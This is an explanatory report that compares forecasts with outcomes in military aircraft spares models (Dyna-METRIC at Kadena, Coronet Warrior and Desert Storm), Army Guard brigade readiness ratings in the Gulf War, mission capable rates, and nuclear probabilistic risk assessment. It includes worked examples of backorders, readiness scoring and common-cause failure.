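| | Mean pipeline 3 | Mean pipeline 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected backorders per part | 0.32 | 2.23 |
| Missing parts in the squadron | 6.4 | 44.7 |
| Availability without cannibalisation | 76.5% | 14% |
| Availability with full cannibalisation | 89% | 71% |

Cannibalisation makes the squadron much less sensitive to a wrong pipeline figure. It also means that the worst shortage alone determines how many aircraft are grounded, whereas otherwise every shortage can ground another aircraft.

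METRIC describes steady flying. RAND later developed Dyna-METRIC, the wartime model mentioned at the start, to handle flying rates and repair times that change from day to day. Hiller, Landis and Cook (1984), in *Reparable Item Supply-Readiness Assessment Using MICAP Data*, applied it to a wing of 48 F-16s that goes from 0.6 sorties per aircraft per day in peacetime to 3 in war. If a part takes 20 days to repair, the pipeline on the tenth day of the war holds everything that failed during ten days at the peacetime rate and ten days at five times that rate. It is therefore three times its peacetime size, and will reach five times after another ten days. For the whole wing, the model predicted nearly 60 missing parts in peacetime and about 270 on day ten, with around 20 aircraft grounded even after full cannibalisation.

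### Buying spares to meet an availability goal

Planners can also start from an availability goal and find the cheapest stock that meets it, which logisticians call readiness-based sparing. The usual method is marginal analysis, in which a program adds one spare at a time, each time choosing the part that gives the greatest improvement per dollar. In the example above, a fifth spare would remove about 0.18 expected backorders if the mean pipeline is 3, but 0.71 if it is 6. A planner who assumed a mean of 3 when it was really 6 would therefore undervalue that spare by a factor of nearly four.

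The choice of goal also affects which parts the program selects. *Applying the Miniature Dyna-METRIC Model for Segmenting War Readiness Spares Kits* (DeGroot, 1988), an Air Force thesis, describes an experiment in which Reeks and McClish used Dyna-METRIC to assemble spares for 12 F-16s on a 30-day deployment. They wanted to keep the share of aircraft grounded for lack of parts below 9 per cent throughout. The computed chance of achieving this was 39 per cent with a kit chosen to limit backorders and 85 per cent with one chosen to limit grounded aircraft, which cost only 13 per cent more.

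In a larger comparison, which DeGroot takes from an article by Blazer, the Air Force's older method produced an F-15 kit with 565 kinds of part, costing $35.5 million. Dyna-METRIC produced one with 325 kinds, costing $26.1 million, that was calculated to still meet the performance goal. The $9.4 million saving was therefore real only if the model was right. The Air Force began using the model for F-15, F-16 and F-111 kits in March 1988.

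### What the model leaves out

The arithmetic depends on several simplifications, most of which DeGroot lists. Some make the forecast too optimistic and others make it too pessimistic.

| Simplification | Likely effect on predicted availability |
|---|---|
| Repair shops never have a queue | Too high |
| The depot never runs out of stock | Too high |
| Cannibalisation always succeeds and takes no labour from other repairs | Too high |
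| Pipelines vary no more than a Poisson distribution allows | Too high |
| Shops repair units in order of arrival, whatever the grounded aircraft need | Too low |
| Bases do not lend each other parts | Too low |
| Any missing part grounds an aircraft for every mission | Too low |
| Planned sorties use up spares even when no aircraft can fly them | Too low |
| Failures increase in proportion to flying hours | Too low if wartime sorties are long |

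Analysts could relax some of these assumptions. For example, the full model allowed the number of parts in the pipeline to vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, although the version for small computers did not. Version 4 could also limit repair capacity, but Isaacson and colleagues, who developed it, called its treatment of those limits inadequate. The list of assumptions alone doesn't show whether the errors would roughly cancel, or which would dominate in a particular case.

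### Shortage records at Kadena

Hiller, Landis and Cook worked at the headquarters of Pacific Air Forces, where they had used Dyna-METRIC and come to distrust its data. Their main test was on the 72 F-15s at Kadena in Japan. For peacetime flying, the model predicted very few missing parts and at most 5 aircraft grounded after full cannibalisation.

They then estimated backorders without using the model's failure rates or repair times. The Air Force already logged the hours for which each part left a hole in an aircraft. Dividing a month's total by the length of the month gives the average number of holes:

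average backorders = logged shortage hours in the month / hours in the month

If a 720-hour month has 1,440 shortage hours for a radar unit, then on average two aircraft lacked one. Cannibalisation cannot reduce that number, because taking a radar unit from one aircraft to repair another leaves the first without one. The part with the most backorders therefore sets a minimum for the number of aircraft grounded.

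Hiller and colleagues did this for each month from June 1982 to March 1983. The minimum ranged from about 8 to 35 aircraft, while the model predicted 5 or fewer. The wing's peacetime condition looked about as bad as the model's forecast for the tenth day of a wartime surge. The total number of missing parts also changed quickly, from 390 in September to 150 in October.

The figures of 8 to 35 aircraft were inferred from shortage logs, not counted on the flight line. More would have been grounded if mechanics did not cannibalise fully, but an aircraft with a missing part may still be able to fly some missions. The records also included seven kinds of part that did not fit the model because they were not repairable. Chance makes the gap look bigger too. The analysts estimated that each monthly average was worth only two to five independent observations, and the highest of many noisy averages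 will usually exceed the highest long-run average. Even together, these problems seem too small to explain the difference between 5 aircraft and 35.

The amount of flying does not explain the gap either. The model's peacetime rate comes to about 1,300 sorties a month, and the wing flew between 844 and 1,841. In the model, failures are proportional to flying, but the number of missing parts did not closely follow the number of sorties from month to month.

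One suspected cause was that reporting rules excluded "cannot duplicate" removals, in which the repair shop found no fault in the removed unit, from the model's data. The aircraft still needed replacements while those units were away. Many of the critical F-15 parts had at least as many of these removals as confirmed failures, so excluding them could halve the computed number of units in the repair pipeline.

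Hiller and colleagues had also left out the time that broken units spend waiting for sub-parts, because they doubted that the program handled it correctly. RAND agreed that this portion was unreliable. For some parts the wait could nearly double the pipeline, although elsewhere they put the change at less than 50 per cent and said it could not explain the whole discrepancy.

The remaining data were not much better. The Air Force updated them once a year, based the failure rates on 15-month averages, and pooled figures from the Pacific, Europe and the United States. Many of the times for ordering and shipping parts from the depot were guesses, often the same guess for every part.

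Such errors can greatly increase backorders, since doubling the pipeline in the worked example multiplied them by seven. But after circulating a draft for a year, the analysts published their study with an added note naming a different cause as the strongest. The repair pipeline varied sharply over time, while the model assumed that peacetime pipelines were steady. A part could run short because its repair had broken down for months. When mechanics cannibalise, one such part can determine how many aircraft fly.

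Hiller and colleagues thought the model was better suited to planning a kit than to judging whether a wing was ready. A kit contains extra stock as insurance against errors, and a planner has to look a year ahead anyway. Someone assessing readiness has to find the few "maverick" parts that are not behaving as planned, and a yearly worldwide average is likely to miss them.

They were promoting a rival method based on the shortage logs, so their verdict calls for some caution. Their method measures the present state of a wing well, but it cannot by itself forecast how the wing would fare in a war. To do that, they had to project the pipelines forward using rules from the same theory, and they warned in a later note that those rules might not apply to real pipelines. They also found a smaller gap between the model and the records at the F-16 wing.

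### The Coronet Warrior exercise

In 1987, Tactical Air Command tested the Dyna-METRIC model in an exercise called Coronet Warrior. A squadron of 24 F-15s flew at wartime rates for 30 days, using only parts from its own war kit and on-site repairs. The command gave the squadron its normal number of maintenance staff and working test equipment from the third day. It allowed only fully mission capable aircraft to fly, because the model has no category for partly capable ones.

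According to DeGroot, who drew on the command's report, the model first predicted that the squadron could fly 96.7 per cent of its planned sorties. The command considered the kit unrealistically good for a unit that had to leave in a hurry, so it cut the stock of the 11 parts that were most likely, according to the model, to ground aircraft. The prediction dropped to 91 per cent. The squadron then flew 98 per cent of its planned hours.

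The model predicted a 9 per cent shortfall in sorties, and the actual shortfall in flying hours was 2 per cent. The two figures are comparable if sorties lasted about as long as planned.

This was a success for the kit, but it is a weak test of predicted availability, because a model could be badly wrong about the number of available aircraft and still predict the sorties well. DeGroot used a scenario that closely matched the exercise's total flying hours, in which the squadron flies 2.3 sorties per aircraft per day for a week and 1.1 after that. A single aircraft can fly up to 3.5 a day, so 16 working aircraft could fly all the sorties scheduled for the first week, and 8 could fly all those scheduled after it. The squadron could therefore have a third of its aircraft grounded in the first week, and two thirds after that, without missing a sortie.

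The model was less accurate on the details of the exercise. It predicted fairly well the use of parts that the squadron only replaced, but significantly understated the spares needed for parts that the squadron also repaired. Those parts failed more often than expected. They also had to wait for test equipment and technicians, which the model assumed were always free. As a result, mechanics cannibalised more than predicted. The squadron still kept the number of grounded aircraft acceptably low because its test equipment could switch between different kinds of part and its technicians could decide what to repair first.

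The worldwide failure rates did not fit well either. Many parts failed less often than predicted, and some failed more often. Rates from the unit's own history gave good estimates, which agrees with the suspicion about pooled data at Kadena.

DeGroot used the exercise to test whether the small-computer version of the model could predict which spares a squadron would need in each third of the month. He compared the predicted number with the number used for each of 61 kinds of part. He had required 80 per cent of the predictions to be correct, but fewer than half were, even when he gave the model the failure rates from the exercise itself.

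That result sounds worse than it is, because DeGroot rounded each prediction down to a whole number and counted it as correct only if it matched exactly. If a part's true average is 2 failures in ten days and its failures follow the Poisson distribution perfectly, exactly 2 will occur in only 27 per cent of ten-day periods. Even a perfect model would therefore have failed his test for most parts in regular use. His finding that 25 of the 61 parts did not fail in steady proportion to flying hours is more informative.

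### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Dyna-METRIC's predictions were too optimistic for Kadena and too pessimistic for the Coronet Warrior exercise, partly because the two tests used different measures. The Kadena test compared predicted and actual numbers of grounded aircraft. The exercise compared predicted and actual amounts of flying, which can stay high even when many aircraft are grounded.

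The squadrons also faced different risks. Kadena depended on a long repair chain that reached back to depots, and any part of it could fail during the ten months the records covered. The exercise lasted 30 days, and its planners deliberately cut off resupply. The forecast therefore assumed no deliveries, so depot delays could not make it wrong, and the command knew exactly what was in the kit.

How the command weakened the kit may also have contributed. It removed spares for the parts that looked worst in the model. When forecasts contain errors, the model is more likely to have overestimated demand for those parts than for others. Cutting their stock would then do less harm in reality than in the calculation. This is a guess, because DeGroot's account does not list the actual demand for the 11 parts.

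*Onward Through the Fog* (Hodges and Pyles, 1990) offers a more general explanation. Pyles, who had helped to develop Dyna-METRIC, and Hodges argue that analyses of spares leave out much of the uncertainty in demand and repair, which makes forecasts too optimistic. The analyses also leave out managers' ability to respond to that uncertainty, which makes forecasts too pessimistic. In their view, whether a forecast ends up too high or too low therefore depends on how much trouble occurs and how much freedom people have to deal with it.

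Most of the evidence on uncertainty comes from Crawford's *Variability in the Demands for Aircraft Spare Parts* (1988), which compared demand data with the assumptions of the standard models and found "pervasive and important" differences. The number of parts in repair varied even more than the number of demands. Crawford concluded that this variability substantially reduces how much the models can be trusted, and that highly variable, larger-than-assumed pipelines reduce availability. Isaacson and colleagues accept much of this in their own description of Dyna-METRIC, which says that demand varies greatly over time and between bases and is not amenable to prediction.

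Greater variability reduces availability even if the average is right. The earlier squadron had a mean pipeline of 3 and a stock of 4, and its pipeline variance was also 3 because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If the variance is 9 instead, using the negative binomial distribution that the full Dyna-METRIC model provides for such cases, expected backorders per part rise from 0.32 to 0.79. Availability falls from 76.5 to 51 per cent without cannibalisation and from 89 to 73 per cent with full cannibalisation. The fall with full cannibalisation is almost as large as the one from doubling the mean. Mechanics can combine many small shortages in a few aircraft, but this does not help with a very large shortage of one part, which greater variability makes more common.

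Managers can also borrow parts from other bases, draw on war kits in peacetime, and speed up handling and transport. In *Estimating Requirements for Aircraft Recoverable Spares and Depot Repair*, Abell, Carter and colleagues show that allowing for such measures lowers the Air Force's computed requirement for spares, but they do not quantify what the measures cost. If the Air Force bought fewer spares for this reason, it would be relying on people to improvise successfully and would have less stock left if they did not.

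Hodges and Pyles describe an analysis that added real peacetime variability, damage from attacks on bases, and some of these responses, such as sharing repair facilities. It found a substantial gain in the availability of combat aircraft. The new model still treated failures as more predictable than they are, so Hodges and Pyles do not claim it was realistic. They argue that adaptable support did better even in a model that understated the need for it, and so should do better still in a real war. This argument supports a choice between two policies without an accurate forecast for either.

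### Predictions for Desert Storm

*Using Sorties vs. Flying Hours to Predict Aircraft Spares Demand* (Sherbrooke, 1997) compared predicted and actual demand for parts over the first 30 days of Operation Desert Storm in 1991, which differed from the war in the plans. The F-15C figures are for aircraft based at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

| | F-15C | F-16C/D |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours, as a share of the plan | 236% | 142% |
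| Sorties, as a share of the plan | 85% | 91% |
| Parts with demand per flying hour overpredicted by more than 25% | 84% | 81% |
| Parts predicted within 25% | 7% | 10% |
| Parts with demand underpredicted by more than 25% | 9% | 9% |

Pilots flew fewer but much longer sorties than planned, averaging 2.8 times the planned length for the F-15C. If a part is as likely to fail on a short sortie as on a long one, a prediction based on flying hours will be too high by the same factor. The data fit this explanation fairly well. The number of sorties predicted demand better than flying hours did for 214 of the F-15C parts, while flying hours were better for 58.

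Sherbrooke then examined more than 700,000 sorties by 24 types of aircraft between 1993 and 1996. After allowing for maintenance that crews put off until the end of the day, he found that each hour after the first added, on average, only about 7 per cent to the demand for parts from a one-hour sortie. He recommended using 10 per cent for planning. At that rate, a three-hour sortie causes 1.2 times the demand of a one-hour sortie, compared with three times under the Air Force's rule. New war plans with longer sorties would have raised the gross value of the required kits by $1.1 billion under the old rule, but the Air Force accepted his results instead.

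Analysts could find and correct this kind of error, but demand is still not easy to predict. Sherbrooke found that some types of mission caused three times as many demands per sortie as others, and that some A-10 bases had more than five times the demand rate of others. His data included few very long sorties, and he warned against extrapolating to them.

Even establishing what had failed was hard. He had planned to link each sortie to the supply demands it caused, but for one F-15 squadron he could match only about 10 per cent of 430 supply transactions to maintenance records by reference number, and fewer than a third by aircraft. So he had to count removals in the maintenance records instead of demands. Errors in such records affect both the inputs to a model and any later check of it.

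Pyles and Shulman (1995) found in *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm* that most types of fighter, at some point in the war, needed about twice as many repairs per sortie as aircraft that had stayed at home. The F-15C needed two to three times as many as soon as it deployed. These results do not necessarily contradict Sherbrooke, because they count crew reports of faults that needed repair before the next mission, not demands for parts. Sorties were also nearly three times as long as planned, so repairs per sortie could double while repairs per flying hour fell.

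Demand for parts also changed for reasons other than longer flights. F-15C pilots who expected to meet enemy aircraft were particularly careful to report anything not working properly. F-117A crews needed more accurate navigation for long missions, so demand for navigation units rose. F-111 crews flew at medium and high altitude and did not need their terrain-following equipment, so demand for its parts fell. Pyles and Shulman could explain these patterns after the war but saw no way to have predicted them, and doubted that they would recur in another war.

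The deployed fighters stayed available despite the extra repairs. During the build-up, every type then in the theatre had a mission capable rate above 75 per cent. Rates fell once combat began, by less than 5 percentage points for most types and by more than 10 for the F-4G, EF-111A and F-117A. Most deployed units did better than the units at home, although standard models would have led planners to expect the much heavier flying to produce larger backlogs and lower availability than in peacetime.

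The good results do not confirm the calculation behind the war kits. The 75 per cent figure was a planning goal for fully mission capable aircraft, a stricter standard than mission capable, and was based on 30 days of war without resupply. The Air Force instead sent large quantities of material in advance, took parts from units that had stayed behind, and set up a daily flight that brought critical parts from the United States in little more than a day. A model that excludes resupply cannot describe such an operation, and the results mainly show how much people and spare resources could compensate for poor forecasts.

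Supporting the deployed aircraft left some units at home less ready. Availability at several of them fell below 75 per cent even though they were flying at peacetime rates, and some had as few as four working electronic jamming pods by the end of the war. The F-15E, F-111F and F-117A had particular trouble with spares because nearly all of them had deployed, leaving few at home to supply parts. Pyles and Shulman warned that a smaller air force, possibly facing a second conflict at the same time, would have less to borrow.

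The basic method remains in use despite these criticisms. A RAND diagram in Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) shows that current models still predict failures, then backorders, then availability, and then use marginal analysis to choose the stock for a unit's kit. The accompanying article considers whether artificial intelligence could improve the failure predictions and concludes that it cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data, so planners will have to keep making assumptions about how parts fail in a war.

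## Do unit readiness ratings predict how soon a unit can fight?

A squadron with plenty of working aircraft still cannot fight if it lacks trained crews. The US military therefore rates whole units from C-1, the best rating, down to C-4. It reserves C-5 for units that are not ready because they are changing their equipment.

Part of the rating is a count of people and equipment. For many years another part was the commander's estimate of how many more days of training the unit needed. The Army had a rare chance to check such estimates during the Gulf War of 1990–91, when it mobilised three National Guard brigades and had to train them.

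### How a unit gets its rating

The Army scores a unit from 1 (best) to 4 on its personnel, the equipment it holds, the condition of that equipment, and its training. The overall rating is normally the worst of the four scores, so a brigade that scores 3 for training and 1 for everything else is rated C-3.

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), has criticised the training score for decades. According to GAO's *Army National Guard* (2000), the training score depended on the commander's estimate, while the Army generally based the other scores on percentages. For example, a unit with at least 85 per cent of its officers and sergeants available to deploy earned the highest rating on that item, and one with 64 per cent or less earned the lowest.

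| Score | Days of training still needed | Meaning as an overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–14 | Can undertake its full wartime mission |
| 2 | 15–28 | Can undertake the bulk of it |
| 3 | 29–42 | Can undertake major portions of it |
| 4 | More than 42 | Needs more resources or training first |

The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010) uses "measure" for largely objective calculations and "assess" for largely subjective judgements. By those definitions, the Army measured people and equipment but assessed training. It told commanders to consider gunnery results and proficiency in essential tasks, but gave them no formula for converting these into days. Commanders could also raise or lower the overall rating on their own judgement.

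### Three brigades in the Gulf War

In 1990 some active Army divisions relied on a National Guard brigade of about 4,000 part-time soldiers to reach full size in wartime. When two of these divisions left for the Gulf in August and September, they took other active brigades in place of their Guard brigades. The Secretary of Defense called up three Guard brigades in November and December: the 48th Infantry from Georgia, the 155th Armor from Mississippi and the 256th Infantry from Louisiana.

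According to GAO's *National Guard* (1991), one brigade's commander at the time rated it C-2 and estimated that it needed 28 days of training, while the commanders of the other two rated theirs C-3 and estimated 40 days. Two weeks later, the first commander lowered his rating to C-3, one of the others raised his to C-2, and the third changed his to C-5. GAO did not say which brigade had which rating because, as it explained in *National Guard* (1998), the ratings of specific units are classified. The C-5 brigade was presumably the 256th, which had received its Bradley fighting vehicles only that March.

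The active Army headquarters responsible for training the brigades distrusted even the revised ratings, so they made their own assessments, relying heavily on exercises that the 48th and part of the 155th had carried out earlier that year at the National Training Center in California. They then wrote new training plans.

| | 48th Infantry | 155th Armor | 256th Infantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the new plan | 91 | 106 | 135 |
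| Days from call-up to end of training | 91 | 106 | Did not finish |
| Army's ruling on combat readiness | Ready | No decision | No decision |
| Deployed to the Gulf | No | No | No |

The plans add up to 332 days and the commanders' original estimates to 108. From these totals, GAO concluded that the brigades needed over three times as long as they had reported. But the commanders had estimated only training time, while the 91 and 106 days also include assembling and processing the soldiers. GAO later put training at 70 days for one brigade and 78 for the other. Training therefore took between 1.8 and 2.8 times as long as forecast, depending on which commander had made which estimate.

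The ratings were further off for planning a deployment. According to GAO's *Army National Guard* (1995), the Army estimated that the two brigades would have needed another 24 days after training before they could deploy, for a total of 115 days from call-up for one and 130 for the other. These totals are roughly three to five times the original estimates.

These figures are an imperfect test, because the brigades trained for as long as the Army's plans required. The Army had no tested criteria for deciding when a brigade was ready, so the head of Forces Command decided from his own observations and his trainers' advice. A lower standard would have meant less training. One active division commander said that Guard brigades could fight immediately, at enormous risk and with many casualties, but thought his own would need about 120 days to train fully. Nearly 9,000 active Army personnel also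 helped with the training, which would presumably have taken longer without them.

The Army attributed the brigades' late call-up to a law that limited reservists to 180 days of active duty, and the war ended while the brigades were still in training. Their staying at home therefore does not prove that their ratings were wrong.

There is better evidence that the three brigades were less ready than reported. All three had difficulty meeting gunnery standards. Some crews had practised repeatedly on an outdated range where they knew the position of every target, so they had learned little about finding targets. Supply staff in one brigade knew the Army's ordering system so poorly that they requested parts for the wrong tank. The personnel counts were also misleading, since about a third of the soldiers could not deploy because of dental problems or incomplete dental records. According to GAO's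 *Army Force Structure*, the Army later acknowledged that it had greatly underestimated how much training such brigades would need.

GAO's *Army Training* (1992) found that the active brigades that replaced the Guard brigades were more proficient on almost every objective measure. Some Guard officers saw a double standard, because active brigades with the same ratings had deployed at once. If units with the same rating could differ this much, the ratings were a poor way to compare units as well as a poor forecast of training time.

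### Later estimates of training time

After the war, the Army's training director, its Inspector General and RAND each modelled how long a Guard brigade with tanks or other armoured vehicles would need between call-up and deployment. In 1995 GAO compared these models with a newer RAND model still in development.

| Days for each stage | Training director | Inspector General | RAND, 1992 | RAND, new model |
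|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | 7 | 7–12 | 11–15 | 12 |
| Training as a unit | 86–91 | 54–84 | 78–125 | 80 |
| Recovery and preparation to deploy | 0 | 7–14 | 7–14 | 10 |
| Total | 93–98 | 68–110 | 96–154 | 102 |

RAND's *Post-Mobilization and Training of Army Reserve Component Combat Units* (Lippiatt, Polich and Sortor, 1992) estimated 79 days in an optimistic case, 104 in an intermediate one and 128 in a pessimistic one. GAO added 17 to 26 days to these estimates for moving the brigade to a larger training site and back.

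The models from the training director and the Inspector General were based on brigades meeting new peacetime goals, such as having about 110 per cent of their authorised strength and platoons proficient in essential tasks. The brigades had not met these goals. In 1993 they averaged 94 per cent of authorised strength, and their platoons were fully trained in only about 14 per cent of the essential tasks. The low end of the range, 68 days, therefore applied to brigades that were better staffed and trained than the real ones.

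The brigades still gave much shorter estimates. One reported needing 37 days of training. Another said 60, although two of its battalions were still learning to use new equipment and it had not brought all its units together for annual training in three years. These estimates left out a full-brigade exercise against an opposing force, which the Inspector General thought could add as much as 38 days. Adding 38 days to the first brigade's 37 gives 75, close to how long training took in the Gulf War. So some of the disagreement was about what training a brigade needed rather than how fast it could learn.

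As of September 1999, all 15 of the Guard's high-priority brigades reported that they could be fully trained in 42 days or less. GAO considered 70 to 80 days realistic, based on the two Gulf War brigades and a 1996 RAND study that estimated 75 to 80 days for better-trained brigades. The reported times also did not reflect large differences in proficiency among the 15 brigades. In one, at least 96 per cent of the crews in every battalion had qualified in gunnery the previous year, while in another, two of the three battalions had no qualified crews.

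Even an accurate estimate for one brigade would not show how soon several could fight, because they compete for trainers and training sites. RAND's *Postmobilization Training Resource Requirements* (Lippiatt, Crowley and colleagues, 1996) projected that up to three brigades could be trained by 108 days after mobilisation. A year earlier, GAO had calculated that preparing all seven brigades with armour, three at a time, could take about 300 days. A later RAND study, described in NGAUS's *Army Should Rethink How It Deploys Guard, Reserve*, concluded that few if any reserve combat brigades could be ready in time for most demands of a major war.

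### Pressure to report 42 days

The scoring rules gave commanders a strong reason to keep their estimates at or below 42 days. Any estimate from 29 to 42 days produced the same training score, but an estimate of 43 lowered that score to 4, and the overall rating with it. Brigade officials told GAO in 1995 that they felt pressure to avoid the lower rating, and some said the same in 1999. Officials in one brigade had once raised their estimate from 42 days to 90, then changed it back after what GAO called a "furor".

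In 1989, before the Gulf War, the Army's Inspector General had already reported that unit commanders were deciding which rating their unit should have, then looking up the number of days that went with it and reporting that number. The number therefore added no information to the rating the commander had chosen.

Superiors could have challenged the estimates but rarely did. Officers in the active units that sponsored the brigades told GAO that the criteria were too subjective for them to dispute an inflated report. Some instead sent their own estimate up the chain of command along with the brigade's.

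Pressure was probably only one cause. Commanders had little guidance on what training to include, and the task ratings they relied on were vague. A platoon could rate itself as "needs practice" whether it met 1 per cent of the standard or 99 per cent. An honest commander could easily have been too optimistic, particularly one who had never taken a brigade through a full mobilisation.

From 2010 the Army based the training score on the percentage of essential tasks in which a unit was trained, rather than on the number of days, which commanders still had to report. A unit with an untrained core task could not score 1 or 2. This removed the reward for reporting 42 days, although commanders still had to judge whether their units were trained in each task.

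### Were the ratings meant as forecasts?

The main defence of the ratings is that the Army designed them to report a unit's resources, not to predict how it would perform in war. An older edition of the Army's regulation, excerpted by GlobalSpec, describes the C-rating as how far a unit has reached prescribed levels of personnel, equipment, training and maintenance, and says the report "is not a unit report card". The Inspector General noted that the forms were clearly labelled as status reports, but that commanders treated them as readiness reports.

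This is a reasonable defence of the personnel and equipment scores. A count of tanks can be accurate even if the brigade later fights badly. The defence is weaker for the training score, which is a forecast because it estimates how many more days a unit needs. In the same passage of the regulation, the Army also told joint planners that the reports provided an important assessment of units' ability to undertake their wartime missions, so planners who used them that way were following its advice.

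In 2000, Army officials also argued that 42 days was a reasonable standard for active units but did not represent the time reserve units would need, and that nobody could estimate that time without knowing the mission. The second point is fair, because the Guard brigades had to prepare for deserts, Korean mountains and a variety of roles. But the Army used the same scale for active and reserve units, and commanders had to enter a number even when they could not know the answer. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022), units report separately on the missions they were designed for and the missions they have been assigned, which at least makes clear what each rating refers to.

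### Problems with the mission capable rate

The mission capable rate avoids the weaknesses of a commander's forecast, since it comes from records of which aircraft could fly. It can still mislead anyone who uses it to judge readiness, in part because it can rise when aircraft fly less. If aircraft are down only because of faults that arise in flying,

mission capable rate = 1 − (sorties per aircraft × average downtime per sortie) / hours in the period

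Suppose that each aircraft flies 20 sorties in a 720-hour month and each sortie leads to an average of 12 hours of downtime. Each aircraft is then down for 240 hours, and the rate is 67 per cent. If the squadron halves its flying, the rate rises to 83 per cent. Real fleets do not follow the formula this closely, as the Kadena records showed.

The rate also leaves out aircraft that are at a depot for major maintenance. If an air force has 100 aircraft, with 20 at the depot and 60 of the other 80 able to fly, its mission capable rate is 75 per cent. Sending ten of the broken aircraft to the depot raises the rate to 86 per cent without making any more aircraft flyable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Different Spin* reported years ago that counting aircraft in depots lowered availability to about 59 per cent for fighters and 45 per cent for bombers. Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness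 plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025), which covers the 2024 rates, likewise warned that the fleet might look worse when measured by availability.

An aircraft counts as mission capable even if it can perform only one of its missions. This makes a large difference for the F-35. McDonald reports in *GAO report finds F-35 sustainment challenges hinder aircraft availability* that its mission capable rate fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, while the share of time it could perform all its missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. Worse maintenance was one reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* adds that Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 decline to accepting new jets whose software did not yet allow them to carry out every mission.

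The average mission capable rate across all types of Air Force aircraft was 67.15 per cent in fiscal year 2024, down from 71.24 per cent two years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. This average gives every type equal weight, so a few bombers with low rates affect it as much as hundreds of fighters. The magazine noted that a weighted average might be somewhat better.

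Air Combat Command's switch from a rate to a number of aircraft removes a wing's incentive to send broken aircraft to the depot, but it doesn't deal with the other problems.

A unit's rating also depends on someone recording the condition of its aircraft correctly. The Pentagon's inspector general found that nine of the ten Marine Corps squadrons it examined had misreported how many of their aircraft were ready, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Marine Aviation Commanders Failing To Report Accurate Readiness Rates*.

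GAO has recently found both low readiness and poor data. Maurer (2026) told the Senate in *Military Readiness* that the services had generally missed their availability goals. Between 2015 and 2024, the C-130J transport met its mission capable goal in one year out of ten, and the Army's Chinook helicopter never met its goal. Maurer also reported that unreliable data had kept the Navy from understanding how short of skills and experience its crews were. GAO made 11 recommendations about those data in 2024, and the Navy still had to act on them in February 2026. GAO had also found that the Navy did not track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty. A similar gap had hidden the Guard brigades' dental problems in 1990.

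## How do computed accident frequencies compare with the accidents that happened?

The Army learned within months how long its Guard brigades took to train, but nuclear regulators judge reactors by accidents that most plants will never have. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of equipment and the error rates of operators to calculate how often such accidents should happen. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first comprehensive assessment of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where Siu and his co-authors work, produced that study.

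The main result is the core damage frequency, the computed number of severe reactor core accidents per reactor-year. Core damage means damage to the fuel severe enough that its radioactive material would significantly harm public health if it escaped from the plant. Each core damage accident counts as one, however much material escapes. Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, and Chernobyl released about 1.2 million. Costs are also uneven. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) attributes nearly 60 per cent of the total damage from 174 nuclear accidents to Fukushima.

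### From a failed pump to a core damage frequency

An analyst begins with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or the loss of the plant's connection to the power grid. An event tree then shows what could follow each one. It branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail, and every path ends with either a stable reactor or core damage.

The probability at each branch usually comes from a fault tree, like those used in equipment development. If any one of several smaller failures is enough to disable the system, their probabilities roughly add up, provided they are small. If several things all have to fail, and they fail independently, their probabilities multiply. The analyst multiplies along each path that ends in core damage, then adds up the paths:

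core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of initiating event × probability of all the failures on the path)

Suppose that a plant loses its grid connection 0.03 times a year. This is close to the US average of 0.031 that Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, use for typical reactors, but the other numbers here are invented. Two pumps can cool the core, and either is enough. Each pump fails if its motor (probability 0.004), its valve (0.003) or its own power supply (0.003) fails, which makes about 0.01 in all. If both pumps fail, the operators have a 0.1 chance of not restoring cooling in time. With independent pumps, this path contributes

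0.03 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.0000003

core damage accidents a year, or one in 3.3 million years.

But the pumps may not be independent. The same crew may have reassembled both of them wrongly, or the same debris may block both inlets. This is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that the model treats as independent. A simple correction uses a beta factor, β, the share of each pump's failures that disable the other pump too:

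P(both fail) = 0.01β + [0.01(1 − β)]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both pumps fail | Core damage from this path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 3.3 million years |
| 2% | 1 in 3,400 | Once in 1.1 million years |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | Once in 310,000 years |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | Once in 160,000 years |

Ayoub and colleagues use a range of 2 to 20 per cent for the share of failures within one system that have a common cause. Even 2 per cent triples the accident frequency computed for independent failures. Common causes also change which improvements are worth buying. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of each other, adding a third makes total failure 100 times rarer. If 10 per cent of failures disable every pump at once, the third pump only reduces the chance of total failure from 1 in 925 to 1 in 1,000.

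Such failures are rare, so regulators pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes data from countries with about 48 per cent of the world's reactors. In 173 cases, a shared cause disabled every redundant component in a group. Emergency diesel generators account for 36 of these cases in 7,259 group-years, or about one for every 200 years of a group's operation. The dominant causes were human actions in design and operation, not manufacturing defects. The database also has nine events that affected different types of component. An analyst who applies beta factors only to groups of identical parts will miss these events, and Chatri and colleagues expect that including them could change results considerably.

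Real models are far larger than this example. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Siu and colleagues collected recent computed core damage frequencies for 61 US reactors. These ranged from about 1 in 250,000 reactor-years to 1 in 10,000, and averaged about 1 in 20,000. For new designs, the computed frequencies range from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million.

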